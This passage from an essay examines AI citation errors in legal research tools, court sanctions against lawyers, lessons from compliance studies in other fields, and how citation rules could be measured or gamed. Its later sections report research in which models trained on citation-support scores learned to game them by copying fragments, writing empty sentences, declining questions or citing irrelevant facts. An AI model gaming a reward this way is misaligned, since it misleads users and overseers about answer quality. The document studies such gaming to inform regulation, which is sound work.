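These figures could all be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and don't present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. But 90% accuracy is still low for a lawyer who relies on many answers. If a brief uses ten answers and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is inaccurate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

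When LexisNexis released a new version in 2024, it said that its promise was "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. LexisNexis was now promising less about the answers than before, but the same about the links. Magesh and colleagues warn that vendors who overclaim could face suits for false advertising. That risk may have encouraged the change, but there is no public evidence that it did.

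### Later tests without the market leaders

The study covers products from 2024. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has since published two reports on legal tools. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the February 2025 report included CoCounsel but tested tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them.

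The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and Vals gave the questions to ChatGPT and to tools from three smaller vendors, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source.

Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Graders gave partial marks, and the lawyers lost some for being brief, so these scores aren't shares of correct answers. On accuracy alone, the legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80%. On *authoritativeness*, which covers whether an answer cites valid and relevant law, the legal tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT.

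The comparison with ChatGPT is useful because it could also find sources by searching the web. If lawyers' personal liability pushed vendors to ground answers in sources, tools built for lawyers should cite better than a general chatbot. They did, but only by six points, and Vals attributes the gap to the vendors' databases. A company would need a good database to sell a legal research tool even if lawyers were never punished for false citations.

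Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A vendor may withdraw for good reasons, such as a test that doesn't suit its product. But the published scores come only from companies willing to release them, and at least one of those companies is a Vals customer. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters was in the published results.

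### Sanctions from *Mata* to late 2026

Court rulings give more recent evidence, though only about errors that somebody caught. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, two New York lawyers had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he calls that assumption naive.

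*Lacey v. State Farm*, two years later, involved professional tools. A lawyer for the plaintiff said in a declaration, quoted by the ABA Journal, that he had prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini and sent it to colleagues without telling them he had used these tools. Nine of the 27 citations in the resulting brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist (*Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation*, Today's General Counsel, 2025). Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing that part of the case, questioned two of the citations. The lawyers corrected those two and sent the brief back with other false citations still in it.

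Two law firms had to pay $31,100 over cases that an AI tool had invented. Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" in his 2025 order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, but did not penalize the individual lawyers. Coverage doesn't show which of the three tools invented the cases, so we can't count this as a failure of the professional tools.

In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel. The court said that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The same month, trial courts in California and New York fined lawyers $2,500 each over filings that contained invented cases. The tool used was recorded as a LexisNexis product.

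Penalties have since become more varied. In June 2026 another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. By autumn, a New York judge had ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In November a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it.

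### Why the rising count can't settle the question

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 American ones, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data.

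People representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose, account for 885 of the American entries. Lawyers appear in 587. Vaquill counted four entries involving American lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October.

The number of decisions depends on how many people use AI, how often they file something false and how often a court notices, so a rise in decisions doesn't by itself show that sanctions fail to deter people. In the invented figures below, decisions rise from 14 to 360 in two opposite ways.

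| | 2024 | 2026, if lawyers check more | 2026, if lawyers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Briefs with a false citation | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| Share of those that a court identifies | 7% | 36% | 9% |
| Decisions | 14 | 360 | 360 |

AI use in legal work has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More people are also filing without lawyers. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found 62% more self-represented civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, in 89 federal districts in 2025 than in 2019, while cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) estimates that AI helped draft about 14% of recent self-represented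 complaints in the categories he examined, excluding those on standard forms. The complaints his method flagged contained more citations than the others, which creates more chances for error.

Detection has probably improved as well. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes courts that made lawyers pay their opponents for time spent identifying false citations, so an opponent can now recover the cost of looking. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records.

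Only the rate of fake citations could show whether lawyers have become more careful. To estimate it, a researcher could draw a random sample of briefs from each year and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. The database wasn't built to measure that rate, and Charlotin says it doesn't track all fake citations.

The entries in Charlotin's database show which errors courts punish. Of the 50 most recent in a May 2026 copy, 42 involved something that didn't exist, usually a case. In only one was the worst error a misdescription of a real authority, though such misdescriptions were common in the Stanford test. Anyone who looks up an invented case can discover that it doesn't exist, while a misdescribed case can pass for aggressive advocacy. So sanctions give lawyers the most reason to check whether a source exists, which is also the part of a citation that LexisNexis guaranteed.

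### The lawyer pays, the vendor builds

None of these rulings ordered a vendor to pay anything. Contracts for business software commonly limit what the seller owes for errors. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), Thomson Reuters' head of product management for Westlaw, writes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. By then customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions, so a 1% error rate would have meant about 15,000 faulty answers.

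Dahn rates the harm from a wrong reference in a correct answer as low, because a researcher who reads the cited case will notice the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. The disagreement is about whether lawyers read the cases. Dahn says that lawyers told the company before the launch that they would never trust an AI answer without checking it, and that most wanted the product immediately, even with errors. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Lacey* evidently did trust AI answers without checking them.

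A fine may make it worthwhile for a lawyer to check that cited cases exist, but not to read them. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $400 an hour and a brief cites ten cases. Looking them all up takes ten minutes, or about $67 of the lawyer's time. If one brief in 20 contains an invented case and courts catch 40% of those, skipping the check carries a 2% risk of a sanction. The check pays for itself if a sanction costs the lawyer more than about $3,300. Vaquill puts the median monetary sanction in cases involving American lawyers at $3,000, not counting any damage to the lawyer's reputation.

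Reading the ten cases takes three hours, or $1,200 of a lawyer's time. Even if 30% of briefs misdescribe a case and courts punish 1% of those, the risk of a sanction is only 0.3%, so the sanction would have to cost $400,000 to justify the reading. Good lawyers read the cases anyway, because they want to win and their clients are paying them to. Those motives long predate AI, and the threat of sanctions adds little to them.

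Pressure on lawyers could still lead vendors to improve their tools. A lawyer who fears a sanction has a reason to pay more for a tool with better citations, and a vendor that already holds the case law can check that a cited case exists more easily than thousands of lawyers can. But this only works if buyers can tell which tool is better. Magesh and colleagues found that legal vendors published no benchmark results, and LexisNexis's terms of use prohibited automated queries, so testers had to paste in every question by hand. A large law firm can run its own trial, but a lawyer practising alone has to rely mostly on advertising.

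Vendors also learn little from sanctions about where they went wrong. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These numbers can't be used to rank the tools because nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without incident.

### Certificates and policies

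By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had responded with standing orders telling lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, and several courts now require a signed statement. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a brief already certifies that they have checked it, so the extra statement adds no new duty to check.

The details of a certification order can weaken it further. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these orders, describes one by a New York federal judge that requires a certificate when a lawyer uses generative AI to prepare or draft a filing, but not when the lawyer uses it for research, where false citations often begin. The order also provides penalties for leaving out the certificate, and a clerk can spot a missing certificate much more easily than a misdescribed case. A lawyer who signs without checking has complied in form, which Meyer and Rowan would call decoupling.

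A certificate can still be useful because it reminds a hurried lawyer of the duty when filing and makes it harder for someone who signed a specific statement to plead ignorance later. Its value depends on what the statement covers. A 2026 change to one state's court rules, described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filings to include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This is closer to requiring a check than a rule that lawyers disclose which software they used, though it may not cover whether the case supports the argument. Courts have also used certificates as a remedy after a failure. In 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* required one from a petitioner who had cited false authorities. One federal appeals court imposed two years of certificates on a single sanctioned firm,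 while another considered and rejected a general certification rule.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case about legal fees, a lawyer used Perplexity's business product to help draft a brief, and the other side reported that the brief contained invented quotations. He filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Volokh had suggested that AI systems might remove the quotation marks from quotations they couldn't verify. Here the lawyer did that himself, and the claims were no better supported than before.

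The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. In July 2026 the judge treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances that relieved the firm of joint responsibility and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

This is the closest match in the legal cases to the deference Edelman described. The firm benefited from a policy that had failed in this case. The judge's decision is defensible, because the policy did require a real review and a firm that trains its staff deserves better treatment than one that doesn't. She also didn't let the policy excuse the person who had ignored it. But the firms in *Lacey* paid, which gave them a financial reason to check whether anybody was opening the cited cases. A firm that can rely on its policy and training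 records has less reason to check.

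## When formal compliance became real practice in other fields

A review policy like the one in *Leiske v. Kidd* is sometimes followed and sometimes exists only on paper. Liability may therefore lead to real checking or only the appearance of it, depending on the conditions around a company. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI citations, but researchers have followed employers, factories and restaurants under legal or public pressure, and some of these organisations did change their behaviour.

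### Two ways for a policy to fail

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In *means–ends decoupling*, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its intended goal.

An AI provider has policy–practice decoupling if its rules require a second model to check every medical answer, but its engineers have turned the check off because it slows the product down. It has means–ends decoupling if a team faithfully confirms every day that citation links open and lead to pages on the right subject, because citations can pass both checks without supporting the facts, as they often did in Onweller and colleagues' tests.

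An inspector who asked only whether the provider had carried out its checks would miss means–ends decoupling, where the checks are done but achieve little. Bromley and Powell thought this was becoming more common because outsiders increasingly demand proof that organisations do what their policies say. Organisations therefore put real effort into activities they can document, whether or not these achieve much.

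### Giving somebody the job

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested seven measures that American employers had adopted to bring more women and black employees into management. The study covered 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Each workplace reported the race and sex of its managers to the federal government every year, and the researchers interviewed its personnel staff about when each measure began and ended.

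They compared each workplace with itself before and after a measure, adjusting for its size, its other policies and the local labour market. This removes the effect of differences between workplaces that don't change over time, such as a long-standing commitment to diversity. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. The last two rows concern outside pressure.

| Measure or event | White women | Black women | Black men |
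|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking programmes | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
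| Federal compliance review | +8% | No clear change | +8% |
| Discrimination lawsuit | +15% | +4% | +3% |

The actual shares changed less than these percentages may suggest. In the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, white women went from 23.0% of managers to an estimated 26.2%, and black women from 1.4% to 1.8%.

Committees, full-time staff and affirmative action plans had the most consistent results, and all three make a particular person or group responsible for progress. Training had the worst results, yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered it and only 11% had full-time diversity staff. Training, mentoring, networking and ratings each worked better for at least one group in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible.

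The goals these people set didn't have to be realistic to help. Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors in which hiring goals had positive effects, even though virtually no employer met them.

Their method can't rule out every other explanation. If a new chief executive appoints a diversity committee and also starts promoting more women personally, the method will attribute the effects of both to the committee. The interviewees also had to report events from decades earlier, although the results held when the researchers used only data from 1990 onward.

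The lawyer who filed the false citations in *Leiske v. Kidd* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so having a committee is not enough by itself. The committees in Kalev and colleagues' study could usually monitor progress using numbers their employers already had to report. A subcommittee that writes an AI policy but never samples the firm's briefs has no comparable data to monitor.

### Being watched and being threatened

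Companies that work for the US federal government have to write an affirmative action plan and assign a staff member with enough authority to carry it out. In Kalev and colleagues' data, 7% of contractors never had a plan, and becoming a contractor didn't by itself increase the share of women or black employees in management. But about a third of contractors went through a federal compliance review, and afterward the odds of white women and black men being in management rose by about 8%.

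The effect of training also depended on whether a workplace had a government contract. At workplaces without one, the odds for white women fell by 9% after training began, and those for black women fell by 11%. At contractors, the odds rose by 11% for white women and 9% for black men. Kalev and colleagues had expected programmes to work better at contractors, because contractors face regulatory scrutiny and usually make someone responsible for compliance.

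Their result for lawsuits is some of the best evidence for the deterrence argument in any of these fields. After a workplace's first discrimination suit, the odds rose for all three groups. The estimates control for the seven diversity measures, so the gains weren't just the effect of a new committee or plan. Edelman may still be right that courts give employers too much credit for their procedures, since an employer can get that credit and also promote more women. But the researchers measured who gets hired and promoted, which is what discrimination suits are about. The equivalent result for defamation suits over AI answers would be fewer false statements about people, and not necessarily better citations.

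Threats seem to work less well when a company can respond by promising to police itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offered lower penalties in return. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

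Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine an organisation's own motives for obeying the law. Facilities that came forward only after a threat may instead have been less willing from the beginning. Either way, a promise made under threat is a poor sign of what a company will do. Facilities with a bad record were also less likely to keep their commitments, and those were the facilities where regulators most needed self-regulation to work. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

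One possible reason lawsuits affected employers differently is that the employers had to answer for whom they promoted, while the threatened facilities could relieve the pressure by signing up to a programme. If so, an AI provider that announces a new citation standard soon after receiving a lawyer's letter deserves less confidence than one whose citations a regulator samples every month.

Customers can also monitor compliance. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied firms in China with ISO certificates, which are supposed to show that a firm meets an international management standard. They found that certified firms chose how far to comply, depending partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. This suggests that professional buyers could get better citations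 from AI providers by testing the ones they receive. People using a free chatbot have less hope of this because they have little to threaten a provider with.

### A duty that employers could decide didn't apply

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, is closer in subject because it regulates software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) explains that employers using such software have needed an independent bias audit since 5 July 2023. They must also publish a summary of the results.

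The audits report an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. By a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites, as a job applicant might, for the published audits and the notices that the law requires for applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

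The study can't establish that most employers were ignoring the law, because the law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its software isn't covered, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*.

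Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result could also have decided it didn't have to publish anything. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if it discloses that choice.

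AI providers can similarly decide which sentences need a source. When a factual claim in an AI Overview has no citation, a reader can't tell whether Google's system searched for a source and found none, or never searched. But outsiders can at least see the unsourced sentence, whereas in New York they can't see an employer's hiring software.

### A grade in the restaurant window

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for many years before it made them show the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted for grade cards. From January 1998, inspectors left each restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Every restaurant began with 100 points and lost a set number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs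 of cockroaches.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied hygiene scores at 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but roughly ten of those 15 points came from two changes in how inspectors calculated scores. Jin and Leslie estimated that hygiene grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points where restaurants had to display them and by 3.3 points where display was voluntary. Restaurants in the voluntary group may have expected display to become compulsory.

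Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, those with an A earned 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose 0.7% for restaurants with a B and fell 1% for those with a C.

Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This drop suggested that kitchens really were cleaner, and that inspectors had not simply become more lenient once a low score could drive customers away.

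Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie's study came out, and supporters cited the 20% finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). But the finding didn't hold up when the three researchers extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and infections were already falling when the grade cards appeared. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern areas that the outbreak hadn't reached.

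Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading, and found nearly the same drop. When they used those counties for comparison and corrected the statistical model, the effect of the cards disappeared.

In a reply defending their conclusion, Jin and Leslie (2019) found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider this unlikely, because the cards would have had to protect ten counties covering 55,000 square miles. The drop also appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before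 inspectors could have reached most of the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak seems to have come largely from one big egg ranch, and safer eggs would have helped the whole region.

The critics are more convincing here, since Jin and Leslie's reply found no clear difference between Los Angeles and its neighbours. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results for scores and revenue, so they have no evidence against them. But we have lost the main evidence that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner and not because inspectors were more lenient.

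Some inspectors do seem to have scored leniently. Makofske's *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* describes a suspicious cluster of Los Angeles scores at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. The county changed its rules in 2017 in response. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* estimates that inspectors adjusted scores to improve the grade in as many as 5,921 inspections. That was 4.2% of the inspections in the sample, but 27% of those where the inspector's choice could affect the grade. Even if each adjustment added five points, the average score would have risen by only 0.2, so these adjustments can't explain a rise of 4.4 points. Inspectors becoming more lenient in general could explain it, and that would be much harder to detect.

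Evidence from other cities is mixed. *Fudging the Nudge* found uniform grade inflation in San Diego and, in New York, scores that varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable. However, Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a study that compared New York City with the rest of the state and linked the city's grades to fewer infections.

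### Four conditions, applied to citations

These studies suggest four conditions under which a formal measure is more likely to change practice. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and no study tested all four together.

| Condition | Support from other fields | Position for AI citations |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody inside is accountable | Diversity committees and staff did better than training | Outsiders mostly can't see who, if anyone, answers for citation quality |
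| Outsiders inspect | Compliance reviews and close surveillance came with real change | Researchers and journalists test some products but can't punish anyone |
| Somebody measures the outcome | Employers had to count their managers every year | Support for a claim is easy to measure, and harm to readers is hard |
| The public sees an inspected result | Grade cards affected restaurants' revenue | Readers mostly see links and have to do the inspecting |

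An accountable person would probably help with citations that fail through neglect. Somebody with the authority to delay a release could have insisted on the one-sentence instruction that improved AI-Q's citations in Hirsch and colleagues' experiment. But managers can't stop a model from confusing 30 pages when it combines them just by deciding to, as they can with promoting more women. Software does have the advantage that a check built into the product runs every time, whereas a personnel manager has to keep reminding colleagues about a hiring policy. The accountable person would matter most when the company decides whether to build the check, and whether to keep it when it slows the product down.

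Outsiders can inspect citations far more easily than a chemical plant, but unlike the regulators that facilities in Short and Toffel's study knew were watching them, they can't impose penalties. If a research team finds that half of a product's citations fail, it can only publish the result, and it can't see whether the company ran any checks. Courts have power over providers, but they see only the answers that somebody sues over.

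Citations compare best with other fields on how easily outcomes can be measured. Ho and colleagues, who were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that the trial would have struggled to detect even a 20% fall. By contrast, checking a few hundred randomly chosen citations gives a useful estimate of how many lack support. But citation scores are more like hygiene scores than hospital admissions, because better support doesn't always come with more accurate answers. If a provider improved its citations but its answers stayed as inaccurate as before, that would be what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling.

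The restaurant cards differ most from what AI products show now. A card reports what an inspector found, whereas a link lets users check for themselves, which few of them do. The revenue figures suggest that people respond when someone else has done the checking and posted the result where they can see it. In Li and Aral's experiment, readers also reacted more to coloured marks showing which claims had support than to links alone.

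Even so, a grade might influence AI users less than diners. Diners can compare the cards in several restaurant windows before choosing where to eat, but an AI Overview appears above the search results without the user choosing it. A restaurant's kitchen also changes slowly between inspections, while a provider can replace its model overnight. A grade for AI Overviews based on Gemini 2 would have misled people once Google switched to Gemini 3, because the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell in Oumi's test.

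The conditions also seem to depend on one another. Training did harm at some workplaces, and those where it did good were under outside scrutiny and usually had somebody in charge of compliance. A public grade without a reliable inspector can reward leniency. Liability provides only some of these conditions. A lawsuit brings in an outsider with real power and may force a company to say who was responsible, but it usually comes after the harm and concerns one answer. The employers in Kalev and colleagues' study had to count their managers every year whether or not anyone sued them, while AI providers have no comparable count for their citations.

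## What a rule could measure, and how providers could game it

A regulator that wanted a yearly count for citations, like the one American employers make of their managers, would first have to choose what to measure. Providers would then have a reason to improve that number with as little effort as possible.

### Six tests, from weak to strong

| Test | Cost | How to pass without better grounding |
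|---|---|---|
| The answer has a link | Almost nothing, since software can count links | Add links |
| The link opens | One automated request | Link to homepages and other stable pages |
| The page is on topic | A call to an AI judge | Cite the top search results |
| The page supports the claim | A call to an AI judge, or a few minutes of a person's time | Copy sentences, say less or refuse to answer |
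| The answer changes when the source changes | Extra runs of the system, usually with the provider's help | Repeat whatever the page contains, true or false |
| A reader can find the passage quickly | Paying people and timing them | Make only simple claims |

Onweller and colleagues found that commercial products already do well on the first three tests. Requiring links could even do harm if a system answers from memory. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions. Asking for citations made the instruction-following models invent far more of them, an effect 47.8 percentage points larger than in the base models. A system that searches first has real pages to cite, so it should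 be less prone to inventing citations.

The third and fourth tests need a judge. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of eight AI judges with labels that a person had reviewed, using 624 pairs of claims and sources from one long report. They had planted errors in about 60% of the claims. The judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of these errors, depending on the type of error, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claim.

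Suppose a product's sources support 80% of its claims. Ignoring unsupported claims that a judge wrongly passes, the most lenient of these judges would pass about 65% of the claims and the strictest about 42%. A provider that could choose its own judge could therefore raise its score by about 23 percentage points, without changing an answer, by using the most lenient judge instead of the strictest. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest but wasn't reliably better at checking support, so paying more wouldn't solve the problem. The judges' error rates come from a single, deliberately difficult report, so they may be lower for ordinary answers.

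In the fifth test, removing a page proves little if another page contains the same fact, so a tester should change the fact on every page, as Abbas and colleagues did. The tester also needs to know how the system behaves when nothing is altered. In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, the model cited a passage every time before they altered it and 79% to 90% of the time afterward, a rate that would look damning without the baseline. A regulator would normally need the provider's help to feed the system altered pages, but an outsider could publish a page, wait for the system to cite it, change a fact on it and ask again.

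The sixth test comes closest to measuring verifiability. If two people each spent up to two minutes looking for the passage behind each of 400 claims, they would work at most 27 hours in total. A provider could pass by quoting its sources and linking to the exact lines, which would help readers. It could also pass by quoting a passage out of context, like the list of things *not* to do during a seizure that Google once presented as advice.

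A system that adds good citations after writing its answer could fail the fifth test but pass the sixth. A rule meant to protect readers should therefore rely on the fourth and sixth tests, and apply the fifth only to providers that advertise answers drawn from vetted sources.

### Can a provider buy better support?

Some citation errors are easy to fix. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) describe software they developed to correct citations in a RAG product. With one of their models, about 80% of the facts that the cited document didn't support appeared in another document the system had retrieved. The software splits an answer into factual points, compares each point with the retrieved documents and moves the citation to the closest match.

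A method that repairs citations mainly by matching keywords usually took under 0.02 seconds per fact and raised one model's overall score by 15.5%. The repaired model scored higher than an unrepaired one that cost 12 times as much. The score counts a question as passed only if the answer does well on relevance, correctness and completeness. The 15.5% is a relative gain, and most of the published percentages are consistent with the model passing 38 of 50 questions before the repair, which would make the gain about six questions. The keyword method lowered the score of another model, whose citations were better to begin with.

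The software also keeps the original number of citations, so even an invented claim gets a link to whichever document resembles it most. A provider that wants sources to support its claims would add a minimum similarity score and delete claims that fall below it, but one that only wants to display citations could run the software as it is.

A provider can also let the model read more of each source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote cited briefs on a laptop, using 63 tasks drawn from research papers. When the model read 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58. This added only about 235 tokens to each brief, though the model also had more to read.

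The model still cited only about 40% of the papers it should have, because its search found only 43% of them. Chaganti multiplies the two shares to get *trustworthy coverage*, which rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Support also reached 0.58 when Chaganti gave the model the right papers, so readers couldn't tell from the support score that a brief relied on the wrong ones.

Chaganti also tried deleting unsupported claims after the model had written a shorter brief. Support rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but the brief cited a smaller share of the right papers (0.27, down from 0.39). A regulator that looked only at support would count this as a large improvement. The study used one small model, and its two automated graders agreed on only 75% of claims, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

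### Training a model on the score

If a rule rewarded a high support score, companies could train their models to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers already use citation scores this way. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), citation quality makes up 20% of a research agent's reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards an agent for citing text it retrieved and for making claims which that text supports. Under its scoring, a claim without a citation gets full marks if an AI judge decides that it needs none, while a partly supported claim gets half. An agent could therefore learn to write more statements that are too obvious to need a source.

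In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can go. They rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. They then tried two common defences: a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

| Training | Support score | Text copied from passages | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined | Match with reference answers |
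|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Reward for support | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All three kinds of training raised the support score and made the answers worse. The model trained only for support copied short fragments, and the one penalized for copying declined to answer most questions.

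Pham and colleagues then gave credit only for sentences that the model wrote itself, that added something to the question, and that the passages supported. Across four models and five sets of questions, the typical error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one model, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33% to 25%. But the models also declined less often when their passages couldn't answer the question.

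Citation rewards can even improve answers. In *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a search agent earned extra credit for backing each step of a correct answer with cited pages. On one test it got 54% of questions right, compared with 41% for an agent rewarded only for correct answers. This took several safeguards, including a limit of 20 counted pages, so that the agent couldn't gain by citing hundreds, and a requirement that the supported facts connect to the final answer. Without that requirement, the agent learned to collect facts that fitted parts of the question but had nothing to do with its answer. Too much weight on citations also lowered accuracy.

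The crudest score would be the number of citations. Naboulsi built an evaluator that used only surface features of citations, and it rated the output of models with later training higher 86% of the time, largely because they cited more. Naboulsi's answer to whether such rewards taught these models to invent citations is "possibly, but not proven". The models could also invent citations simply because they are following a request for sources.

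A regulator would therefore need to publish support scores alongside answer length, refusals and accuracy. It should also use a judge whose scores the provider hasn't used to train its model.

### Complaints and random audits

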